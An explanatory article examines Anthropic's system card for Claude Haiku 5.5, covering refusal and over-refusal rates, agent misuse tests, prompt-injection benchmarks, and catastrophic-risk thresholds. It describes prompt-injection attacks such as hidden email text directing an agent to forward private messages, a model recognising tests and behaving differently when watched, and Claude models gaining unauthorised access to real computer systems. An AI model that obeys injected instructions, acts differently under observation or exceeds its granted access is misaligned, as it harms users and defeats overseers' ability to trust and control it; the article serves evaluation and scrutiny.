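# Anthropic's System Card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026)

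## The model, the system card and the policy behind it

Claude Haiku 5.5 is the small, fast and cheap language model in the Claude 5.5 family from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic released it on 7 October 2026 with a system card, a document in which a developer reports what a model can do, how it tested the model's safety and why it decided to release it. Most of the public evidence about the safety of Haiku 5.5 comes from that card and from shorter texts Anthropic published alongside it.

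Claude Haiku 5.5 was the third Claude 5.5 model released within a month, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, on 22 September (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model for everyday tasks, later that month. Anthropic also compares Haiku 5.5 with older models (Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and its direct predecessor, Haiku 4.5) and with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes those two as a single model in two configurations. Fable is open to general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

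Anthropic built Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work that needs quick answers. The model's page in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists classification (sorting texts into categories), extraction (pulling set facts out of them) and routing (sending each request to the system that should handle it). The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), adds summaries, database queries, live customer support and browser use, and gives a running cost about 75% below that of Haiku 4.5. It also recommends the model as a subagent. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or operating a computer, as well as answering questions, and a subagent does part of a job for another model. Anthropic's product page, also titled *Claude Haiku 5.5*, describes how a larger model can plan the work and hand the pieces to many copies of Haiku at once.

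These uses affect which safety tests matter. A model that fills in web forms or sorts customers' emails all day reads a lot of text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to make the model act against its user. A person will probably check only a few of the outputs at that volume.

Haiku 5.5 accepts text and images and produces text. It can write out step-by-step reasoning before it answers, and it is the first Haiku model to let developers set how much effort it spends. Anthropic (2026) describes its training in two short paragraphs in the Transparency Hub, the part of its website that summarises its safety work. The training data were a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, some user data and text from other models. Anthropic then trained the model further to make it a helpful assistant in line with Claude's "constitution", the company's statement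 of the values it wants the model to have. The paragraphs for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are almost identical in wording, and none of the three descriptions gives the model's size or the amount of data.

### The card and the documents around it

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. CAISS, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but tested no models. Its aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. Both qualities are worth checking in any system card, since the company that writes it also sells the product.

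The system card is the full report on Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic's documentation links to it with the description "Safety evaluations and deployment decisions". The Transparency Hub has a much shorter summary with selected results, where Anthropic refers readers to the card for everything else. The launch announcement is written for customers and has one section on safety, along with others on performance, pricing and availability.

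The hub is convenient, but it covers only selected topics, and these differ from model to model. For Haiku 5.5 it covers election questions, the model's conduct as an agent, and catastrophic risk; for Sonnet 5.5, political even-handedness and honesty; and for Opus 5.5, conversations about disordered eating. A topic missing from the hub may still be in the card, and readers cannot use the hub to compare the three models on honesty, for example. The trade press article *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) includes figures on harmful requests and on wrongly refused harmless ones that Anthropic left out of its hub summary.

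Anthropic's references in the hub give part of the card's layout. Sections 5.1.1 and 5.1.2 cover harmful requests to the model when it works as a coding agent and when it operates a computer. Sections 5.2.1 and 5.2.2 cover prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads, and Section 8 covers capabilities. The series seems to share this numbering. The Sonnet 5.5 card also covers capabilities in Section 8, with honesty in Section 6. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, TheZvi's review of a later card, places training in Section 1 and the catastrophic-risk evaluations in Section 2.

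The date at the top of the hub's Model Report, October 2, 2026, applies to the whole page, which also covers other Claude models. A reader could easily mistake it for the date of the Haiku card, but it is five days before the release. Anthropic's cards have their own dates. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is dated the day that model launched.

Anthropic also corrects cards after publication. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and had a changelog by 11 June. The company had put the wrong model name on figures in three sections and misstated the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test. These corrections are small, but they mean that a number from a card is specific to the edition it came from.

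### From safety levels to thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out how the company tests, before release, whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and how it matches safeguards to the result. Anthropic writes, applies and amends the policy itself.

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under an older system that gave the whole model a single safety label. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had placed it at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), citing an especially low risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. ASL-2 carries fewer restrictions than ASL-3, the level of the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

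Anthropic has since moved to version 3 of the policy, and in its 2026 cards it assesses each danger separately, judging whether a model has reached a stated capability. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if a person with only basic technical training could get substantial help from it in producing chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. CB-2 is a higher threshold and concerns the development of novel ones, which takes rare expertise. A model would reach another threshold, for autonomy, if it could replace large groups of leading scientists, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where rapid progress might be dangerous.

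Alignment risk is Anthropic's term for the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic grades this risk differently, in words, and rates Haiku 5.5 "low". On weapons, Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2, based largely on comparison with stronger models.

Haiku 4.5's ASL-2 and Haiku 5.5's CB-1 are on different scales, so the change from 2 to 1 does not mean that the Haiku line has dropped a level. An ASL number refers to the set of protections around a model, while a CB number refers to something the model can do. The hub's entry for Opus 5.5 uses both: Anthropic deployed that model "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". A model treated as CB-1 can therefore have stricter protections than Haiku 4.5 had.

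Anthropic gives Haiku 5.5 no ASL number in the hub, so there is no exact conversion for it. Anthropic says only that the model has the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. One can conclude only that Anthropic now takes the weapons risk from its smallest model more seriously than it did a year earlier.

The thresholds also changed during 2026. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's reasoning about catastrophic risk across its models, includes thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel weapons that were updated since the previous edition. Two verdicts on CB-2 from different months may therefore rest on different wordings.

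The Risk Report also matters for the Haiku card because Anthropic uses it to support its overall view of alignment risk, rather than arguing the case again for every release. The August edition predates Haiku 5.5. Its long argument about misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and a system Anthropic calls Model 2, and a single section near the end covers other models.

Anthropic decides whether a model has reached one of these thresholds by judging the results of many tests together, without a fixed cutoff score. TheZvi, reviewing the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks which higher number would have triggered the biological threshold. The review objects that an outsider who had every score in a card still couldn't work out the verdict. It grants that the method leads to good decisions most of the time, and agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of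 CB-2.

Anthropic measures much of the progress in Haiku 5.5 against Haiku 4.5, so the earlier model's card serves as a baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safeguards, conduct as an agent, broad alignment, possible welfare, tendency to find shortcuts through tests, and potential for misuse in making weapons. It omits at least one subject that previous cards had reported on, namely scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes.

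Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results on those scenarios, and Willison (2025) quotes its explanation. In all three, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the test when it didn't write this, and so did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, weakens good results especially, since a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well. It also means there are no full 2025 results on these scenarios to compare with newer ones.

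### Who ran the tests, and on what

Anthropic tested its own model and used other AI models for part of the work. In some of its election tests, another model follows instructions from Anthropic's policy experts to play a user who keeps trying, over several messages, to get Claude to break the rules. In the political tests of Sonnet 5.5, a second Claude model graded the answers. Automation lets a company run thousands of conversations, but the grader may miss the same problems as the model it grades.

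Outsiders contributed some of the test material. Gray Swan, an AI security company, created a prompt-injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since changed its name. Gray Swan also provided an automated attacker that had been honed against previous Claude models. Using outside material has some value because the developer doesn't choose the questions, but it is a weaker check than having an evaluator examine the model independently and publish the findings.

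Opus 5.5 had more outside scrutiny than Haiku 5.5. Anthropic says that external evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before release, including Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help. It cites external testing in that model's card to support its judgement on AI research. Anthropic names no outside evaluator for the judgements on catastrophic risk in its hub entry for Haiku 5.5. It used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, without the human experts and participants it brings in for stronger models, because it considers Haiku 5.5 not to be at the frontier.

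A score also depends on how much of the finished product the test includes. Anthropic reports many results for both the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, and claude.ai, Anthropic's own app. The model gets no added instructions in the API setting, but in claude.ai it gets a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it follows in every conversation.

The same model can behave quite differently through the API and on claude.ai. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views on political topics 41.4% of the time through the API and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints.

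Live products have additional safeguards that most of the tests leave out. Anthropic runs automated filters that detect and block attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. It also uses monitoring and real-time probes, which are detectors that run while the model is in use. Anthropic told CNA that Haiku 5.5 is also the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against a narrow set of high-risk hacking requests. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise in the hub, its results for agents are for the model without such additional safeguards, and Help Net Security reports the same of the tests with harmful requests. One exception is a set of prompt-injection tests, for which Anthropic published results with and without the probes.

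If attacks of one type succeed 5% of the time against a model without filters, to take an invented figure, they might succeed far less often behind filters that catch most of them, or just as often behind filters built for something else. The 5% score does not show which, but it does show how the model would behave if the safeguards around it failed. For that reason, Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability with the cyber safeguards switched off. These results describe what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and an ordinary customer may see nothing like them.

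The versions Anthropic tested also differed slightly from the ones it released. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic used a near-final draft of the claude.ai system prompt for its tests involving harmful requests, and a pre-release version of the model for one of the hacking evaluations.

Customers do not all get the same product. Security professionals who qualify for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can have some of the hacking restrictions reduced. A firm that builds a support assistant on the API does not get the claude.ai system prompt and has to write its own instructions. It also decides which tools and private data the assistant can reach, and Anthropic's tests cannot anticipate every decision. Anthropic found that the model still has weaknesses in sensitive conversations, including some about self-harm and eating disorders, and advises API developers to add their own safeguards.

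## Tests of harmful requests, election questions and attacks on agents

Anthropic tests ordinary misuse with requests that break its Usage Policy, the company's rules for how people may use Claude, and with legitimate requests on the same subjects. The model should refuse the first kind and help with the second. A test with only the first kind would give a perfect score to a useless model that refused everything.

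### Elections

The election test starts with 600 single requests that Anthropic based on patterns in real use. Half are legitimate questions, and half are harmful requests, such as to spread false information about how to vote or to write material that frightens people out of voting. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests, both through the API and on claude.ai. It refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300. Haiku 4.5 refused none, but Anthropic says the difference is within the margin of error.

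A model with a small failure rate could still get a perfect score on 300 requests. One that mishandles 1% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of handling all 300 correctly (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The result therefore makes a failure rate much above 1% unlikely, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero.

The longer conversations are more informative because Haiku 4.5 had room to improve on them. An AI plays the user, and a conversation passes only if Claude responds appropriately throughout. Haiku 5.5 passed 99% of these conversations through the API and 98% on claude.ai, up from 93% and 87% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says these are the highest pass rates of any recent model it tested.

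Such conversations are harder than single requests because each message can look innocent. A user might ask about deadlines for postal votes, then ask for a leaflet about them, then for a version with the wrong date. The test covers only the kinds of persuasion that Anthropic's policy experts thought of, and someone running a real influence campaign may try others.

### Other harmful requests

Anthropic ran similar tests on weapons, extremism, tracking and surveillance, child safety and mental health. Help Net Security reports that, with a near-final claude.ai system prompt, Haiku 5.5 gave what Anthropic counts as a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests. The model wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. These requests were all on sensitive topics, where a cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake, so the rate of wrong refusals in everyday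 use is probably lower.

An average over such different topics can hide a weak result on one of them. In longer conversations, Haiku 5.5 improved on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance, but it did worse than Haiku 4.5 on weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt. Help Net Security doesn't give the size or cause of this decline, which matters most to firms that build on the API. The training that made the model refuse fewer harmless questions may also have made it easier to coax into helping with weapons, though Anthropic's published summary doesn't confirm this.

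The model's weakness in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders is difficult to measure, because most people who ask about calories have ordinary reasons, but for a few the question is a warning sign. The Transparency Hub has no figure on this for Haiku 5.5, but it does for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested with requests such as calorie targets below safe levels and ways to hide how little one is eating. Through the API, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response 95.64% of the time, slightly less often than Opus 5 (96.89%), and it refused none of the ordinary questions about nutrition, body image and recovery. The strongest model in the family therefore failed on about one risky request in 23, so the weakness is not limited to Haiku 5.5.

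### Misuse of agents

A harmful request is more serious when the model can act on it. Anthropic first tested how the model handles such requests in Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude, using 61 forbidden requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. The forbidden requests included writing malware, helping to flood a website with traffic until it fails, and building software to monitor people without their consent. The permitted ones included testing a website for weaknesses and analysing the results of an authorised trial break-in. Anthropic ran each request ten times because a model's response to the same words can vary.

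Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and assisted with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. There were 610 runs of each kind. Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse in about 96 of the forbidden runs, compared with about 204 for Haiku 4.5, and failed to help in about seven of the permitted runs, compared with 69. A developer can easily raise the refusal rate by making a model warier of all security requests, but the model then helps with fewer permitted ones. Haiku 5.5 improved on both measures, so it got better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

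Help Net Security reports that the safeguards around Haiku 5.5 block penetration testing (authorised trial break-ins), so in the live product a filter may stop permitted work that the model itself would accept.

The 84.3% is an average over requests and repeats, and quite different patterns could produce it. Most of the forbidden requests might get through once or twice in ten tries, in which case a patient user could resend a request until it worked. Or nine or ten of the 61 might get through nearly every time and the rest never, which would point to particular gaps that Anthropic could close. The average also measures only refusals, so a run in which the model agreed to write malware but produced something useless lowers it as much as one in which the malware worked.

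The second test gave the model control of a computer in a closed-off environment and asked it to do 112 harmful tasks. These involved spying on people or gathering their data without consent, producing and distributing harmful material, or large-scale abuse. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of them, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic describes no matching set of permitted tasks for this test, so its summary does not show whether Haiku 5.5 also refuses legitimate computer work more often.

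| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 does much better than Haiku 4.5 on both tests. The differences among the newer models mean less, because the tests are small. The coding test has 61 requests, so a model's score changes by 1.6 points if it always refuses one request instead of always accepting it. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 differ by less than that, and the whole range from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.1 is equivalent to fewer than five requests. On the computer-use test, Haiku 5.5 leads the two larger 5.5 models by the equivalent of three or four tasks.

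These rates also measure only each model's willingness to help, not its ability. Mythos 5.1 refused the most, but in September Anthropic described it and its counterpart, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models the company had released. If Mythos 5.1 complied with a harmful request, it could do far more damage than Haiku could with the same request.

In both agent tests, Haiku 5.5 still complied with roughly one forbidden request in six, far more than the three in 1,000 in the chat tests. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic chose different requests for each test and because a system prompt helped Haiku in the chat tests. Even so, a business that deploys Haiku as an agent shouldn't rely on the 99.71% from the chat tests.

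### Hidden instructions

The user is the attacker in the misuse tests but the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker is whoever wrote the email, web page or file that the agent reads. NIST, the American standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells Claude to forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

Anthropic's main benchmark for these attacks comes from Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. The same organisations worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model proved vulnerable. Staff of the three AI companies, whose products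 were among those attacked, co-wrote the research paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

When Anthropic used the benchmark to test Opus 5 in July, it contained 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The scenarios cover coding, the use of software tools, and computer use, where the model looks at a screen and clicks and types as a person would.

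The main measure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. It was 83.2% for Haiku 4.5, 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5.

The 7.1% combines three quite different levels of risk. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of cases in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% in graphical computer use. The simple average of these rates is 9.5%, so the benchmark must give computer use less than a third of the weight. Customers whose agents work through a screen face more than three times the combined rate, and Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser use.

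### What 15 attempts say about one

A rate for 15 attempts is hard to picture, and it is tempting to convert it into a rate for one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Solving for p gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k). With k = 15, the 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 would correspond to about 11% per attempt, and the 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 to about 0.5%. The per-attempt rate for graphical computer use would be a little under 2%. On this reckoning, a single attempt is about 23 times as likely to succeed against Haiku 4.5 as against Haiku 5.5. The 15-attempt rate fell only twelvefold because 83% is already close to the maximum of 100%.

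But the attempts are not independent. Some attacks are much better written than others, and some scenarios are much easier to exploit, so successes cluster. If attacks worked half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, a single attempt at a random scenario would succeed 5% of the time, and the formula would predict a 54% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The true figure would be 10%, because at least one of the 15 attempts would almost certainly succeed in the weak scenario and all of them would fail in the others.

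Published results for older Claude models show the same effect. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures for one and 15 attempts against Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one, 10 and 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 on an older Gray Swan test with very strong attacks.

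| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Success predicted if independent | Success published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every case, and the gap is largest at 100 attempts. Rounding doesn't explain this, because with 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would still predict 2.2% for Opus 5.

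Used in reverse, the formula underestimates the one-attempt rate. For Opus 5, it gives 0.13% per attempt from the published 15-attempt rate of 2.0%, but the measured rate was 0.2%. The true one-attempt rate for Haiku 5.5 is therefore probably somewhat above 0.5%. Anthropic plots that rate in a chart but states only the 15-attempt figure in its text.

Outside a benchmark, attempts can depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person who sees one wording fail can write a better one. And if a thousand copies of Haiku read the same page containing an attack, the attack will tend to work on all of them or none.

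### Comparison with other models

In July, Opus 5 had the lowest 15-attempt rate of the models in Anthropic's comparison. Schneier on Security lists 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the benchmark has not changed since, Haiku 5.5 at 7.1% is close to Sonnet 5, the medium-sized Claude model, and better than the strongest competitors of that time. Anthropic's October chart also includes three Chinese models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, but they were not scored on the graphical tasks. Haiku 5.5 did worst on those tasks, so the Chinese models' overall scores may look better than they should.

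Anthropic produced all of these figures itself, using a benchmark that others built. Gray Swan has since started its own public tracker. It says it funds the tracker independently and controls the findings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates within 15 attempts, ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. The article has no figure for Haiku 5.5, but it gives a sense of scale for Anthropic's figures. No Claude model scored below 2.3% on the tracker, whereas Anthropic reports 1.0% for Opus 5.5 on the earlier benchmark. A difference of a few points may be due to which attacks the testers used.

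Anthropic ran the benchmark without the extra protections in its products, which can greatly reduce successful attacks on browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in the browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without those protections and in none of 129 scenarios with them. Without protections, attacks on the smaller Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time, so larger models are not always more resistant.

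### The trained attacker

A fixed list of attacks becomes a less useful test over time because developers can train against it. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such static tests create a false sense of security. Anthropic's second prompt-injection evaluation tries to address this with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which was refined against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran it 200 times in each of 54 coding and computer scenarios, for a total of 10,800 runs.

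Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in both coding and computer use, which is in line with Anthropic's most advanced models. The same attacker succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and 19% on computer use.

The attacker succeeded more than half the time on Haiku 4.5 and almost never on Haiku 5.5, which is good evidence that Anthropic removed or covered the weaknesses the attacker had learned to exploit. A new model from the same developer, with similar training, might well have inherited some of them. Attacks often carry over from one model to another: Zou reports that between 15% and 50% did in earlier Gray Swan tests.

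The test doesn't measure how well Haiku 5.5 would resist an attacker trained against it. An attacker learns whatever works on the models it practises on, and a new model may have weak points it had no reason to look for. Anyone with an API account can now look for them. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 is also somewhat uneven. Anthropic doesn't say which earlier models the attacker practised on. If they included Haiku 4.5 or a close relative, the attacker was better prepared for Haiku 4.5 than for Haiku 5.5, and some of the large drop from 58% would reflect that difference rather than the new model's strength.

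In the computer-use tests, the trained attacker succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time within 15 attempts, which works out at nearly 2% per attempt, and probably more. The two evaluations use different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. But a set of ready-made attacks did many times better against Haiku 5.5 than a system built to attack Claude, so the trained attacker's success rate can't be an upper limit on what attackers can achieve. The benchmark is the safer guide for a firm that plans to use Haiku 5.5 on unfamiliar websites.

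## Judgements about catastrophic risk: weapons, AI research, misalignment and hacking

Anthropic judged most of the catastrophic risks of Haiku 5.5 by comparing it with stronger models. It says the model is less capable than its most advanced ones and, on most tests, less capable than Opus 5. From this it concludes that Haiku 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy. Anthropic argued similarly in June, when it noted that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, and in July, when it noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. This method saves a lot of testing, but it makes each judgement about a smaller model depend on earlier judgements about larger ones.

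### Known weapons

Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, the threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the model scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated tests related to this threshold, but below Opus 5. Anthropic ran no tests with human experts or participants.

Automated tests alone can't show that a model meets CB-1, because they check only the model's answers, and the threshold concerns what a person with a basic technical background can do with the model's help. A model might answer well and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask, or it might help in ways that the test questions don't cover. To show that a model meets the threshold, Anthropic would have to give people with that background a suitable task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' results.

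"Treated as meeting" therefore describes a precaution. Anthropic assumes that the model could give this kind of help and adds safeguards to match. If the assumption is wrong, the main drawback is that filters block some legitimate questions. Wrongly assuming that the model couldn't help could be far worse, so it makes sense to act on modest evidence. Haiku scores similarly to Sonnet 5, which is reason enough to give it the same protections.

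Those protections include the automated filters on weapons requests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* describes them as allowing biology research questions while limiting requests that Anthropic considers likely to cause harm. Sonnet 5.5 has the same biology safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit research capabilities people could use for good or harm. Anthropic thus has two levels of protection for models it places between CB-1 and CB-2.

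*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters that the company had not noticed earlier. The Next Web gave the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though not above "low". The gap, which came before Haiku 5.5, shows that a safeguard can be missing for a long time without the company knowing. It is not evidence of how well the filters work when they are on.

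### Novel weapons

For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic's argument has three steps:

1. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 do not meet CB-2.
2. Haiku 5.5 is less capable than those models in this area.
3. A model that is less capable than one below the threshold must be below it too.

Anthropic states the first two steps and takes the third for granted.

The first step draws on tests with people, at least for the strongest models. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter TheZvi quotes results from one such test in the later Mythos 5.2 card. In two research scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 experts said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2,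 like earlier models, often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new minor variations were.

For the second step, Anthropic estimates that Haiku 5.5 is above Sonnet 5 in this area, below Opus 5, and well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. This ranking is rough. In its entry for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic puts that model's abilities at or below the level of Opus 5. If so, Haiku 5.5 can't be further behind Sonnet 5.5 than behind Opus 5, but "well below" suggests that it is. This doesn't change the verdict, because either way Haiku 5.5 is below all these models except Sonnet 5.

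The third step assumes that a model that is weaker overall is also weaker at the capabilities that matter for the threshold. Anthropic reports one exception, in which Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. But Anthropic says the model struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long, open-ended research tasks, so it could replace human experts only to a limited degree.

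This is a good answer to the CB-2 question. Developing something new takes many steps, and being better at one of them doesn't make up for failing at the others. The stronger models fell short on judgement in open-ended work, and Haiku 5.5 is weak there too. When a company runs many tests, it is also normal for a weaker model to score higher on one of them, sometimes by chance. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the size of the lead, so a reader can't tell whether chance explains it. The answer is less complete for a user who already has most of the expertise and needs help with only one step.

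Even if Anthropic were slightly too lenient about Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 could still be well below the threshold, so the judgement about Haiku 5.5 is safer than the judgement about Opus 5.5 on which it depends. A change in the threshold's wording is unlikely to have distorted the comparison. Anthropic (2026) revised the definition for novel weapons on 26 May, in version 3.3 of its policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company released Haiku 5.5 and the three models in the first step after both changes, within about five weeks of one another.

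### AI research

Anthropic uses the same argument for AI research. Opus 5.5 did not cross the higher threshold for dramatically accelerating such research, and Haiku 5.5 is much less capable, so Anthropic concludes that Haiku 5.5 doesn't cross it either. Anthropic also cites its capability index, which combines many tests into one score. Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93, but in its summary Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 only as "well below Opus 5.5".

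According to TheZvi, five points on this index roughly double a model's chance of success at a given task. The 1.19-point gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would therefore mean an increase of about 18% in the chance of success (2^(1.19/5) ≈ 1.18). "Well below" presumably means a much larger gap, but the same calculation is impossible without Haiku 5.5's score.

Few people would dispute that Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Opus 5.5 at research, but the verdict on the stronger models is more contentious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, in the August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed, which is the level at which the threshold applies. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company kept its rating for this risk at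 "low", but less confidently than before. Its best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure much further progress.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. In his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, he cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is for a later internal model, which he considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. He also cites a point estimate of 1.88 for AI progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. He argues that Anthropic can't say with confidence that the true figure is below 2, because the interval includes 2.

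He then quotes Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects a certain acceleration. Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

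None of this suggests that Haiku 5.5 could dramatically accelerate AI research by itself. But the threshold concerns the pace of research across a whole company, while Anthropic's argument compares one model with another. Haiku 5.5 can work as a subagent for Opus 5.5, and many cheap copies might speed up the company's research somewhat even if none of them could lead a project. Anthropic's summary doesn't estimate that contribution.

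### Misalignment

Comparing Haiku 5.5 with stronger models is less useful for assessing alignment risk. Anthropic acknowledges that a less capable model can still behave in ways its developer did not intend, and it rates the risk of Haiku 5.5 causing catastrophic harm in this way as "low".

Anthropic rated the risk from Haiku 5.5 "low", one step worse than the rating some earlier models received. In June, it rated Sonnet 5 "very low", although it considered the risk higher than for previous Sonnet models. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Haiku 5.5 is more dangerous than Sonnet 5, because Anthropic raised its general estimate in August, between the two releases, for reasons unrelated to Haiku.

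The reason was a series of incidents in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions. In all of these tests, the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards.

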